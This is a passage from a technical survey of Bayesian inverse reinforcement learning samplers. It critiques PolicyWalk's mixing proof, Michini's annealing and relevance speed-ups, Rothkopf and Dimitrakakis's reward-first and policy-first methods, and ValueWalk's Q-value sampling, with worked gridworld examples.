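Ramachandran and Amir also offer a proof that PolicyWalk needs few steps. A chain mixes rapidly if the number of steps it takes to get close to its long-run distribution grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions, which here is the number of states. A bottleneck prevents rapid mixing because two regions each hold much of the probability and the chain has little chance of crossing between them.

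Log-concave densities, whose logarithm never dips below the straight line between two of its points, have no such bottlenecks. Applegate and Kannan proved that the grid walk mixes rapidly on these densities, and that it tolerates small departures from log-concavity. In the form that Ramachandran and Amir use, the walk gets within ε of the target in

$$O\left(N^2 R_{max}^2\, L^2\, e^{2b} \log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

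steps. Rewards lie between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$. L limits how steep the log density is: changing every reward by at most x changes the log density by at most Lx. The number b is the furthest the log density may dip below a straight line between two of its points.

The posterior does dip. An optimal Q-value is the highest of the Q-values that the different policies achieve, and each of those is linear in the rewards. The maximum of several linear functions is convex, so it sags between its endpoints. The proof therefore only limits the depth of the sag. No Q-value can lie outside ±$R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$, so if the log density adds up N of them, each multiplied by β, it can't dip by more than its full range:

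$$b = \frac{2\beta N R_{max}}{1-\gamma}$$

If the prior is uniform and $R_{max} = O(1/N)$, b stays constant, L grows like N, and the bound becomes $O(N^2 \log 1/\varepsilon)$. This condition on $R_{max}$ means that the permitted rewards shrink in proportion as states are added.

This argument has several gaps. The log density has one term for each observed action, so the N in b should be the number of observations, and the exponent grows with the data. Michini's test problem has 225 states but 5,000 observed actions, which makes b about 22 times as large as the formula gives. The derivation of L divides the largest possible difference in log density by the width of the reward range, which doesn't limit how much the log density can differ between points that are close together. The derivation's conclusion still holds, because changing every reward by at most x can't change a Q-value by more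 than x/(1 − γ).

The bound also leaves out the step size δ. *Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions* (Frieze and Kannan, 1999) analyses the same walk and requires a grid fine enough that the density barely changes within a cell, which typically means a δ of about 1/L. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and 16 observations, L is 160, so each reward between −1 and 1 would need about 320 grid values.

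The proof leaves out the softmax denominators, so its density differs from the correct posterior. Raising a reward never lowers any Q-value, so the density in the proof peaks where every reward is at its maximum, and the walk can always reach that peak without moving to a lower density. The correct posterior can have several separate peaks. A similar range argument covers it, because each observed action's log probability can vary by at most $4\beta\gamma R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. This makes the exponent up to 2γ times as large, so the theorem still holds for the correct posterior, but with a worse constant.

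### Why rescaling does not remove the condition

Ramachandran and Amir argue that $R_{max} = O(1/N)$ is "not really a restriction". One can sample small rewards, compute their mean and multiply it by a constant, which changes neither the optimal policy nor the relative sizes of the Q-values.

This is true of a single reward function but not of the posterior, because shrinking the rewards weakens the evidence exactly as lowering β would. With 16 states and β = 1, for example, sampling rewards between −1/16 and 1/16 and then multiplying them by 16 gives the same distribution as sampling between −1 and 1 with β = 1/16. The rescaled samples therefore belong to a model in which the demonstrator chooses almost at random.

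In the three-square gridworld, a demonstrator moves right from B 85% of the time if the reward in C is 1, and 53% of the time if it is 1/16. For an observer comparing "the goal is C" with "the goal is A", one move right multiplies the odds in favor of C by 5.5 in the first case and by 1.11 in the second, so the observer needs sixteen such moves in the second case to learn as much as from one in the first. Raising β to 16 would make each move as informative as before, but it would also return b to its old value, because b depends on β times $R_{max}$.

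The table uses β = 1, γ = 0.9 and one observation for each of 16 states. Its last column gives an upper bound on how often a demonstrator with two actions could choose the better one.

| $R_{max}$ | b | exp(2b) | Ceiling on choosing the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | about 10²⁷⁸ | over 99.99% |
| 1/16 | 20 | about 2 × 10¹⁷ | 75% |
| 1/320 | 1 | 7.4 | 51% |

Even with the recommended shrinkage, the factor that the O-notation treats as a constant is about 2 × 10¹⁷. Reducing it to single digits makes the demonstrator's choices nearly uninformative. Adding states at a fixed β has the same effect. With 1,000 states and $R_{max}$ = 1/1000, the ceiling is below 51%.

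This trade-off comes from the density used in the proof, where b is also the largest possible difference in log likelihood between two reward functions. The demonstrations can therefore never favour one reward function over another by more than a factor of $e^b$, and keeping b constant as the problem grows keeps that limit fixed. The theorem thus guarantees fast mixing when the data can move the posterior only a limited distance from the prior, which is already easy to sample.

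An upper bound of 10²⁷⁸ steps is compatible with a walk that mixes in a thousand, so none of this shows that PolicyWalk is slow. Proving slow mixing requires a different argument, such as finding a bottleneck. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a run with informative demonstrations.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless rely on the theorem, citing "rapid finite-time mixing guarantees" as a reason to trust their samples. They fix the length of the vector of feature weights at 1 and set β separately, so their rewards don't shrink as states are added. They compute a confidence bound on the robot's loss from a binomial formula that treats the samples as independent. In their tests on small random gridworlds, the bounds were correct almost every time, so the samples seem to have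 been good enough there, though the theorem doesn't explain why.

### How the walk behaves in practice

Ramachandran and Amir checked their samples on a 16-state MDP. They generated many reward functions, kept those that led the demonstrator to produce the same trajectory, and plotted the rewards of two arbitrarily chosen states next to PolicyWalk's samples. The two sets of points looked very similar. This is encouraging for a problem of the size in the table above, but a plot of two rewards might not show a discrepancy in the other fourteen.

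Bajgar and colleagues ran a stronger check of PolicyWalk on a three-by-three gridworld, with a reward of 10 at the goal and −30 at an unsafe square. They gave each of the nine rewards a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10, which put the problem far outside the theorem's conditions. A statistical test found no significant difference between PolicyWalk's samples and those of ValueWalk, their own Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method, for any of the nine rewards. PolicyWalk can therefore reach the right distribution on a small problem. But they drew a million samples with PolicyWalk and only 1,000 with ValueWalk, because PolicyWalk's successive samples were much more strongly correlated.

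Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had less success with PolicyWalk. In exploratory experiments, they found that the starting point mattered most. They got the best results by starting from the reward found by Ng and Russell's linear-programming method, a choice Ramachandran had also suggested to them privately. Starting from a random draw from the prior generally did worse. They saw no benefit from restricting the walk to a grid and used an ordinary Metropolis-Hastings sampler instead.

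A converged chain no longer depends on where it started, so this sensitivity suggests that their chain had not converged, although they report checking that 10,000 samples were enough. The proposals may be the cause. The sampler they describe draws a whole new reward function from the prior each time, and with many states and informative data, such a draw will almost never be as plausible as a good starting point. The chain would therefore stay near its starting point, for a reason that doesn't apply to PolicyWalk's small steps. This makes their results better evidence about the choice of proposal than about the 2007 algorithm.

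PolicyWalk is still used without its grid, in versions that sample with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. These versions keep only the original route from a proposed reward to its Q-values and then to its likelihood. *Walking the Values* includes one such version, and the experiments in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also use one. The linear formula for the values makes this possible because, as long as the optimal policy doesn't change, the coefficients that update the Q-values also give their gradient. In the 2025 experiments, 100 warm-up steps and 200 to 1,000 further steps were enough for each run, and the analysis used every other sample to reduce autocorrelation.

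### Michini and How's speed-ups

Michini and How (2012) were the first to try to make PolicyWalk practical for larger problems, in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*. They argue that PolicyWalk's inefficiencies "prohibit its use for even moderate problem sizes". Michini's thesis gives a fuller account and traces the problem to two causes.

PolicyWalk proposes reward changes as often for states far from any demonstration as for states the demonstrator visited. Changing a remote state's reward hardly affects the likelihood, so the walk accepts nearly every such proposal and that state's reward wanders. The space of reward functions also has as many dimensions as there are states, so the walk may take a very long time to find its plausible regions.

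To deal with the first cause, Michini gives each state a relevance score between 0 and 1:

$$\rho(s) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{s' \in D} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert s - s' \rVert^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

The sum runs over the demonstrated states, w sets how quickly relevance fades with distance, and Z scales the scores so that the highest is 1. The sampler still picks a state s at random, but it proposes a change to that state's reward only with probability ρ(s), and otherwise picks again. Because some rewards will rarely change, the walk starts at the most probable rewards under the prior.

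To address the second cause, Michini uses a cooling schedule from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes a random search steadily greedier. The sampler raises the ratio of posteriors to the power 1/T before deciding whether to accept a move. In the experiments, 1/T was 25 + i/50 at iteration i, so the sampler rarely accepted unfavourable moves even at the start, and did so less often as it ran.

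The test problem, Room World, is a 15-by-15 grid divided by walls into five rooms. One room contains positive rewards, the central room contains negative ones, and all other rewards are zero. The simulated demonstrator took the optimal action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. It gave 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. At each iteration, Michini computed the optimal policy for the current reward and counted the demonstrated actions that differed from that policy.

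Plain PolicyWalk settled at about 500 disagreements after roughly 600 iterations. With cooling, it reached the same level about three times faster. Adding the relevance scores made it about ten times faster than the plain version, with about half as many disagreements. The loss fell sooner with w = 0.1, which practically confines the search to visited squares, but levelled off higher than with w = 1, which also includes their surroundings. Because the demonstrator sometimes acted at random, even the true reward would give about 190 disagreements over the 5,000 actions, so the improved versions came fairly close to the best possible score.

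These figures measure how quickly the sampler finds one reward function that fits the demonstrations. They give little evidence about whether it samples the posterior correctly. In 600 iterations, plain PolicyWalk proposes fewer than three changes per state on average, which is far too few to explore a distribution over the rewards of 225 states.

The two changes also affect the samples differently. Relevance scores alone don't change the target distribution, because a move and its reverse remain equally likely and no state's score is exactly zero. But in a run of realistic length, the remote rewards stay near their starting values, so the samples greatly understate how uncertain those rewards are. The wandering that Michini set out to remove partly reflects real uncertainty. The demonstrations also provide some information about remote states, since a demonstrator who never enters a room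 gives some evidence that it contains no very large reward.

With cooling, the sampler no longer targets the posterior. In the gridworld example, the second proposal's rewards are nearly two-thirds as plausible as the current ones, so PolicyWalk would accept them with probability 0.64. Raised to the 25th power, that probability falls to about 1 in 65,000. Michini acknowledges that annealing is typically used to find the peak of a posterior. A cooled run can supply a reward to plan with, but its samples are spread much too narrowly to measure uncertainty about that reward.

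## Sampling the reward and the demonstrator's policy together

PolicyWalk takes β as given, so once the sampler has a candidate reward, the softmax rule determines how often the demonstrator picks each action. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead infer the demonstrator's policy jointly with the reward, so an observer who doesn't know how carefully the demonstrator chooses can learn that from the demonstrations too.

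### A prior in two parts

The model starts from a prior over reward functions, p(R), and a conditional prior over policies, p(π | R), which describes how a demonstrator with reward R might behave. Their product is a joint prior over rewards and policies. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis draw the model as a graph with one arrow from the reward to the policy and another from the policy to the demonstrations. Because the reward affects the demonstrations only through the policy, someone who already knew the policy exactly would learn nothing more about the reward by watching further actions.

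Their Lemma 1 gives the posterior over rewards for any choice of the two priors, provided the demonstrator reacts only to its current state:

$$p(R \mid D) = \frac{p(R)\int p(D \mid \pi)\, p(\pi \mid R)\, d\pi}{\int p(R')\int p(D \mid \pi)\, p(\pi \mid R')\, d\pi\, dR'}, \qquad p(D \mid \pi) = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The integral over π averages the probability of the recorded actions over the policies the demonstrator might follow given R. If p(π | R) is concentrated on the softmax policy for a known β, the integral reduces to the softmax likelihood. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis keep the softmax but put a gamma prior on β, so a reward and a β together determine the policy.

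For the walker at the fork, the café and the library differ in value by 1. Suppose the observer no longer knows β and gives it the density exp(−β), the gamma prior that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use in their tests. Averaged over β, a coffee lover visits the café with probability ln 2, or 0.69, and a book lover with probability 0.31. One visit therefore makes "coffee" 69% probable and a second makes it 81% probable, compared with 88% and 98% when the observer knew that β was 2.

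The second visit also changes the odds less than the first. Given the "coffee" reward, one trip to the café raises the probability of another from 0.69 to 0.72, because it suggests a higher β. The actions are independent given the policy, but not given the reward alone.

### The Metropolis-Hastings sampler

The first of the two samplers repeats these steps:

1. Draw a reward function R̃ from its prior and a coefficient β̃ from the gamma prior.
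2. Solve the MDP for R̃ and compute the softmax policy π̃.
3. Compute the probability of the demonstrations under π̃.
4. Move to the new reward, β and policy with the acceptance probability below. Otherwise record the current ones again.

Each proposal ignores where the walk currently is, which makes this an independence sampler. The acceptance probability follows from the general Metropolis-Hastings rule. The posterior density is proportional to the likelihood times the two priors, and the proposal density is the product of the same two priors:

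$$\frac{p(D \mid \tilde R, \tilde\beta)\, p(\tilde R)\, p(\tilde\beta)}{p(D \mid R, \beta)\, p(R)\, p(\beta)} \cdot \frac{p(R)\, p(\beta)}{p(\tilde R)\, p(\tilde\beta)} = \frac{p(D \mid \tilde R, \tilde\beta)}{p(D \mid R, \beta)}$$

The priors cancel, so the sampler accepts with probability min{1, likelihood ratio}. The prior still matters because it decides which proposals turn up.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give a general formula that correctly divides the posterior by the proposal density, but line 5 of their printed algorithm divides the *likelihood* by the prior density of R̃ and β̃. This removes the prior twice. In the long run, such a chain visits each point in proportion to the prior times the ratio of likelihood to prior, which is just the likelihood, so it samples as if the prior were flat.

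This makes no difference for the reward in the experiments, where each reward has a uniform Beta(1, 1) prior, but it matters for β. One example is the three-square gridworld with one observed move right from B, known rewards of 0 in A and B, and a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on C's reward. If the walk is at a reward of 0.8 for C with β = 3, and the proposal is a reward of 0.5 with β = 1, the move right has probability 0.98 at the current point and 0.70 at the proposed one. The correct rule accepts the proposal with probability 0.71. The printed rule multiplies each likelihood by exp(β), so it accepts with probability 0.10.

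With this single observation, the printed rule has no proper distribution to sample from. As β grows, the probability of moving right approaches 1, so the integral over a flat prior on β is infinite. The walk would move to the largest β it had drawn so far and rarely leave. The same happens whenever every recorded action is the best one under a range of rewards. Demonstrations that contain a mistake under every candidate reward would limit β, but still at too high a value.

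An earlier draft by Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis correctly uses the likelihood alone, but prints "max" where the acceptance rule needs "min". As written, that rule accepts every proposal, so the sampler returns the prior. These look like typing errors, and the published paper doesn't say which formula the code used.

The gamma prior also causes a problem, even with the correct rule. The simulated demonstrators had values of β up to about 20, but the prior gives values above 20 a probability of about two in a billion, and the largest of 10,000 draws is typically near 10. The sampler would almost never propose the true β of the most consistent demonstrators, so it would treat their choices as noisier than they were. This probably did little harm to the policies in those tests, which were greedy with respect to the estimated reward, but it makes the samples of β unreliable.

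With independent Beta priors on the rewards, only the priors distinguish a high β from large rewards. In a second paper, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) instead use a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards are nonnegative and sum to one. This fixes the scale of the rewards and so gives β a definite meaning.

### What proposing from the prior costs

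An independence sampler draws each proposal independently of the last, so it can't reuse the previous policy as PolicyWalk does and must solve the MDP again for each proposal. But a program can draw all the proposals in advance and solve their MDPs in parallel.

The larger cost is the number of proposals. Wang (2020), in *Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms*, derives an exact answer for continuous problems. Let w* be the largest value that the ratio of the target density to the proposal density reaches anywhere. From the worst starting point, the distance between the chain's distribution after n steps and the target is

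$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{w^*}\right)^n$$

where distance means the largest disagreement about the probability of any event. In this setting the target is the posterior and the proposal is the prior, so w* is the highest likelihood divided by its average under the prior.

Suppose β is known and the demonstrations narrow each of three rewards to a tenth of its prior range. The posterior then occupies a thousandth of the space and w* is 1,000, so about 4,600 steps reduce the distance to 0.01. With ten rewards, the same accuracy takes about 46 billion steps.

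That formula applies to the worst-case starting point. Brown (2026), in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, studies a chain that starts from a draw from its proposal distribution, as it would in practice. Relative entropy is the average, over the target, of the logarithm of the ratio of the target density to the proposal density. For this sampler, it measures how much the observer has learned from the demonstrations. When the relative entropy is large and the log ratio stays close to its average, the logarithm of the required number of steps is approximately equal to the relative entropy.

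So the sampler does worse as the demonstrations get better. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report that 10,000 samples, with the first 2,000 as burn-in, were sufficient for both of their tasks. By Brown's rule, 10,000 steps can handle a relative entropy of about 9.2, roughly enough to halve the plausible range of each of 13 rewards. The tests in their draft went up to 200 states. If the demonstrations narrowed the range of each of 200 rewards by only 5%, the sampler would need almost 30,000 steps. The samples may have been good enough for planning, since a policy can depend on a few features of the reward, but they probably didn't represent the whole posterior in the larger problems.

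Running several chains may not expose this. Brown proves that inaccurate runs of this algorithm can pass diagnostics based on the sampler's output, including R-hat. The chains can agree because they have all missed the small region where the posterior lies.

A simpler method also draws many rewards and values of β from the prior, but it weights each draw by its likelihood and averages them, without a Markov chain. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared this with Metropolis-Hastings on a five-state problem, using up to a million samples in total, divided among one, two, four or eight chains. Over 1,000 runs, the results slightly favoured a single chain. A small difference is expected, since both methods rely on the prior to produce a good candidate.

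### Sampling the rewards that the agent received

The second sampler adds one more unknown, the sequence of rewards that the demonstrator received. The reward function is now stochastic. In the experiments, each visit gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the reward function specifies the probability of a 1. In the graph, the received rewards depend on the reward function and on the recorded states and actions.

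Gibbs sampling updates some unknowns while holding the others fixed, then swaps. The version in Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis is a hybrid, because one of its two stages contains a Metropolis-Hastings test:

1. Treat the current sequence of received rewards as if it were data, and draw a new reward function conditional on it.
2. Draw a new β from its prior, compute the softmax policy, and accept or reject the new values by comparing likelihoods.
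3. Draw a new sequence of received rewards from whichever reward function the walk now has.

With a Beta prior, the first step only involves counting. If the current sequence contains seven 1s in ten visits to a state, a uniform prior on that state's payout probability becomes a Beta(8, 4) distribution. In the second step, the correct ratio is the likelihood ratio, but the printed algorithm again divides by the priors. This error has the same effect on β as before.

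Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis say only that this procedure may work better than arbitrary proposals. A specific advantage is that the next proposal tends to be similar to the current reward function, because the walk generates the reward sequence from that function. For a state with 100 visits and a payout probability of 0.5, the proposed probability typically differs from the current one by about 0.07. A state that the demonstrator never visited gets an entirely new draw. The sampler thus takes small steps where the data are informative and large ones where they are not, which should reduce the inefficiency of proposing from the prior.

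It also produces a distribution over the rewards the demonstrator received, which is useful if those rewards are of interest. But behaviour gives no direct evidence about individual rewards, because the assumed demonstrator chooses according to *expected* rewards and so acts the same way whether its last visit gave a reward of 1 or 0. The sampled sequence simulates the rewards that a plausible reward function would have produced. Its accuracy depends on the distribution assumed for individual rewards, which Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis acknowledge is a strong assumption.

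Treating the reward sequence as an extra unknown doesn't change what the observer should believe about the reward function, because nobody observes the payouts and summing over all possible sequences gives back the basic model. In the experiments, though, the Gibbs version produced less consistent policies than the plain sampler, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis presume that estimating the reward sequence caused this. Since correct versions of the two samplers have the same target, the difference would have to come from how well each chain explored it. The paper doesn't report acceptance rates, which might have explained why the more local proposals did worse.

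### Inferring the policy first

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf find a parametric form such as the softmax "rather awkward and hard to justify". They consider it more natural to specify how far from optimal the demonstrator is likely to be, which reverses the order of inference. Their second paper is mainly about several tasks with related rewards, but this idea also applies to a single demonstrator.

The observer first puts a prior on policies and updates it with the recorded actions, which requires no reward function or planning. For instance, if the demonstrator went right on 17 of 20 visits to a square, a uniform prior on the probability of going right becomes a Beta(18, 4) distribution.

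A policy is ε-optimal for a reward function if, from every state, following it loses less than ε compared with acting optimally. For each policy π, this defines a set of reward functions:

$$\mathcal{R}^{\pi}_{\varepsilon} = \left\{ R : \max_s \left[ V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s) \right] < \varepsilon \right\}$$

The observer doesn't know ε and gives it a prior F. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, give the original choice as the density exp(−ε), which makes large losses improbable. For a given π and ε, rewards inside the set share the probability according to a base measure λ, and rewards outside get none. If there are finitely many candidates, λ can simply count them. The probability that the true reward lies in some set B is then

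$$p(B \mid D) = \int \int_0^{\infty} \frac{\lambda(B \cap \mathcal{R}^{\pi}_{\varepsilon})}{\lambda(\mathcal{R}^{\pi}_{\varepsilon})}\, dF(\varepsilon)\; p(\pi \mid D)\, d\pi$$

To compute this for a finite list of candidate rewards, the observer draws K policies from p(π | D) and fills in a matrix of losses, with one row per policy and one column per reward:

$$\ell_{ij} = \max_s \left[ V^*_{R_j}(s) - V^{\pi_i}_{R_j}(s) \right]$$

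As ε increases, the set of acceptable rewards changes only when ε passes an entry of this matrix. Sorting the entries as ε₁, ε₂, … turns the inner integral into a sum:

$$\hat p(B \mid D) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{k} \frac{\lambda(B \cap \mathcal{R}^{\pi_i}_{k})}{\lambda(\mathcal{R}^{\pi_i}_{k})}\, F\big([\varepsilon_k, \varepsilon_{k+1})\big)$$

Here the set with subscript k contains the rewards acceptable for ε between $\varepsilon_k$ and $\varepsilon_{k+1}$. With the exponential prior, that interval has probability $e^{-\varepsilon_k} - e^{-\varepsilon_{k+1}}$. The printed sum omits the factor 1/K that appears in the line before it. Without this factor, the probabilities add up to K, which rescaling easily corrects.

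The formula is undefined when no candidate reward makes a sampled policy ε-optimal for small ε, because the fraction becomes zero over zero. One remedy is to restrict ε, for each policy, to values that admit at least one reward.

### A small loss matrix

The gridworld example has three candidate rewards, each summing to one: all the reward in C, all of it in A, or a third in each square. The first row of the matrix below is a policy that goes right everywhere. The second row is a policy that goes right from B and C but left from A, where it bumps into the wall and stays. This second policy could appear among the samples if the demonstrator never visited A, since the data would then include no actions taken there.

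| Policy | Reward in C | Reward in A | Equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right everywhere | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Left from A, right from B and C | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |

With the exponential prior on ε, "reward in C" and "equal rewards" each have a probability of about 50% under the first policy. Under the second, "equal rewards" has a probability of more than 99.9%. If the policy posterior weights the two policies equally, the combined probabilities are about 25% for "reward in C" and 75% for "equal rewards".

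A constant reward does so well because every policy has zero loss under it. Ng and Russell noticed this degeneracy, and the optimality prior makes it worse. For a fixed policy and any prior on ε, a candidate with a smaller loss is always at least as probable as an equally weighted candidate with a larger one. A constant reward is therefore always at least as probable as any other candidate with the same weight.

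More data don't help. Suppose the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, its reward is in C, and the observer has watched long enough to know its policy exactly. The policy sometimes goes left, which loses up to 2.6 under the true reward and nothing under equal rewards. The method gives the true reward a probability of 4% and equal rewards 96%. Under the softmax model, the probability of C would approach 1, because a demonstrator with equal rewards would go left half the time, and this one doesn't.

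Even so, the method can yield a good policy. Averaging the three rewards with these probabilities gives 0.32 in A and B and 0.36 in C, and the best policy for that average is to go right everywhere. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also choose a policy by maximising expected utility. Their Dirichlet prior almost never produces an exactly constant reward, but nearly constant rewards have nearly zero loss and are favoured in the same way. The approach therefore suits apprenticeship learning much better than reward learning, unless the modeller excludes nearly constant rewards from the candidates.

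### The sample bound

For policy-first inference with a finite set of rewards between 0 and 1, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf bound the expected error in the value function that comes from using K sampled policies:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert V - \hat V \rVert_{\infty} \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{K}}\left(2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\ln K}\right)$$

With γ = 0.95, values lie between 0 and 20. The bound is 2.1 for 1,000 policies and 0.7 for 10,000.

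The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean. It applies the inequality to one point at a time but states the result for the largest error over all points, which needs a further step. Replacing ln(2/δ) in the proof with ln(2N/δ) fixes this, where N is the number of points and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With five states and 1,000 policies, the change raises the bound only slightly, from 2.1 to about 2.3.

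The bound doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. When data are plentiful, the policy posterior is narrow but no harder to draw from, whereas a sampler that proposes rewards from their prior needs exponentially more draws. But the bound covers only the error from sampling policies. It doesn't show that the resulting distribution over rewards is sensible. In the gridworld, it would hold even for the answer that gave the true reward a probability of 4%.

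This method also doesn't extend to an infinite set of rewards, as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf point out, so in that case they draw N rewards from a prior and use these as the candidates. At least one candidate then has to be close to the demonstrator's reward, which is again hard to get by chance when there are many states. Filling in the matrix also requires solving the MDP N times and doing K × N policy evaluations, which is a million evaluations for K = 1,000 policies and N = 1,000 rewards.

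### The five-state chain

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared the two orders on a chain of five states, with γ = 0.95. The reward was 0.2 at one end, 1 at the other and 0 in between. The demonstrator was a reinforcement learner that built a model of the chain and took an exploratory action 1% of the time. It did not follow the softmax rule, and its policy changed while it was learning.

The comparison used demonstrations of 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and between 10 and 10,000 samples. The reward-first method drew rewards and β from their priors and weighted them by likelihood. The policy-first method used the loss matrix. The baseline was an imitator that copied the policy estimated from the data. It did rather well because the demonstrations were long for a problem with five states. The policy-first method was consistently better than the imitator, while the reward-first method converged slowly.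 Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call the reward-first method "very inefficient" with long demonstrations. They note that the policy-first method takes longer per sample, by a constant factor.

The slow convergence fits the theory. The reward-first model has five unknowns, β and four rewards, since the fifth reward follows from the others. Ten times as much data typically narrows the plausible range of each unknown by a factor of about √10. If that holds for all five, a draw from the prior becomes 10^2.5, or about 316, times less likely to land in the right region.

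But this means the experiment compares two samplers as much as two models. For the reward-first model, it used draws from the prior, the method that loses the most efficiency when the data are informative. A chain that takes small steps through the same posterior, as PolicyWalk does, might have needed far fewer samples. The experiment also measures the loss of the resulting policies, so it couldn't have revealed a bias toward nearly constant rewards.

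### Which order to use

Probability theory alone doesn't favour either order, since any joint distribution over rewards and policies factors both ways:

$$p(R)\, p(\pi \mid R) = p(\pi)\, p(R \mid \pi)$$

In both models, the reward posterior is an average of p(R | π) over the posterior for the policy, but the modeller specifies different factors. A modeller who starts from the reward specifies how it produces behaviour, then uses Bayes' rule to derive p(R | π). If the model starts from the policy, the modeller has to specify p(R | π) directly. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do this using only the loss, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of optimal under a reward, but not how probable that reward makes the behaviour.

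Starting from the reward also helps with unvisited states. A reward-first model uses planning to predict what the demonstrator would do in them, based on what it did elsewhere. If the demonstrator heads for C from B, the model infers that it would probably do so from A too. A prior that treats each state's action probabilities separately can't make that inference, so the sampled policies act arbitrarily in unvisited states. Because the worst state determines the loss, a single such state can make an otherwise good reward look bad, as in the second row of the gridworld matrix. This problem could hardly arise in the chain, which had thousands of observations of five states.

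Later work also gives the reward-first model some support. Tossou and Dimitrakakis tried the models from both 2011 papers on blackjack, gridworlds and tic-tac-toe, and mention in a footnote that a reward-first model gave the best results, though they don't report figures for the others. They also explain that the policy-first model is hard to use beyond a finite list of reward functions, because one would have to consider every reward function for which a policy is ε-optimal.

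Their own variant puts the prior on Q-values instead of rewards. The Q-values determine the policy directly, so the method needs neither planning nor a model of the environment. With flat priors, finding the most probable Q-values is a convex optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. But the variant returns a single estimate instead of a distribution, and it turns Q-values into action probabilities with the same softmax rule that the optimality prior was meant to replace.

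## Sampling without re-planning at every step

A sampler needs the optimal Q-values for each reward it proposes. PolicyWalk's check avoids some of this planning, but it only works when there are few enough states to store in a table. In a video game, finding the optimal Q-values means training a reinforcement learner from scratch. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor for a single proposed reward in an Atari game, and a chain needs thousands of proposals.

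### Running the Bellman equation backwards

The Bellman equation is slow to solve for $Q^*$ because $Q^*$ appears on both sides. It is easy to solve for the reward, which appears only once. ValueWalk, the sampler that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in *Walking the Values*, therefore proposes a table of Q-values and computes the reward that goes with it:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

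This takes a single pass through the table. The sampler then computes the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the reward.

ValueWalk can sample Q-values rather than rewards because, in a discounted MDP, every table of Q-values is optimal for exactly one reward function. But the table and the reward function must have the same number of entries. If the model's reward depends only on the state, almost any table of Q-values would imply a reward that also varies with the action, so ValueWalk samples one value per state instead.

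In matrix form, the equation is R = (I − γP)Q. If a′ is the best action in s′, the entry of P for the pairs (s, a) and (s′, a′) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking a in s. Otherwise, the entry is zero. P therefore changes with Q only when the best action in some state changes.

### Two rooms and a determinant

Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms, X or Y, and can either stay or move to the other room. Moves never fail, γ is 0.9, and each of the four state-action pairs has its own reward with a standard normal prior. The demonstrator has β = 1, and the observer has seen it move from X to Y once.

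| | Stay in X | Move from X | Stay in Y | Move from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Q | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Implied reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Proposed Q | 9.5 | 9 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Implied reward | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | −0.45 |

The proposal changes one Q-value and two rewards. Staying is now the best action in X, which raises the value of X from 9 to 9.5. The immediate reward for moving from Y to X must therefore be lower to keep that action's Q-value at 8.1.

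The demonstrated move has probability 0.71 under the current values and 0.38 under the proposed ones, a ratio of 0.53. The prior density of the proposed rewards is 0.58 times that of the current ones. Multiplying these two ratios gives 0.31, but this is not yet the correct acceptance probability.

The prior is a density over rewards and the walk takes place among Q-values, which stretch the space of rewards by different amounts in different regions. If staying is best in both rooms, the Q-value of staying in either room is ten times its reward. A unit of volume among rewards then becomes 100 units among Q-values. If the agent instead leaves X and stays in Y, only one direction stretches and the factor is 10. The standard correction is to multiply the prior by the determinant of the map from Q-values to rewards:

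$$p_Q(Q) = p_R\big((I - \gamma P)Q\big)\, \det(I - \gamma P)$$

| Best actions | Determinant | Volume of Q-values per unit of reward volume |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in both rooms | 0.01 | 100 |
| Leave X, stay in Y | 0.10 | 10 |
| Leave both rooms | 0.19 | 5.3 |

The proposal reduces the determinant from 0.10 to 0.01, so the correct ratio is 0.031 instead of 0.31. Without the determinant, the sampler would give rewards that make staying optimal in both rooms ten times too much weight relative to rewards that send the agent to Y.

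The determinant of a large matrix is slow to compute, but this one changes only when some state's best action changes, so a program can store it between steps. Bajgar and colleagues also report that leaving it out made no significant difference to their samples. This is probably because, where moves are deterministic, the determinant depends only on the loops in which the optimal policy ends up, with each loop of k steps contributing a factor of $1-\gamma^k$. Their gridworld has a goal that ends the episode, and a policy that always reaches it has no loops. If the optimal policy reaches the goal under nearly all the plausible rewards, the determinant is nearly constant. It would matter more in a task where the data don't show whether the demonstrator settles in one place or keeps circulating, as in the two rooms.

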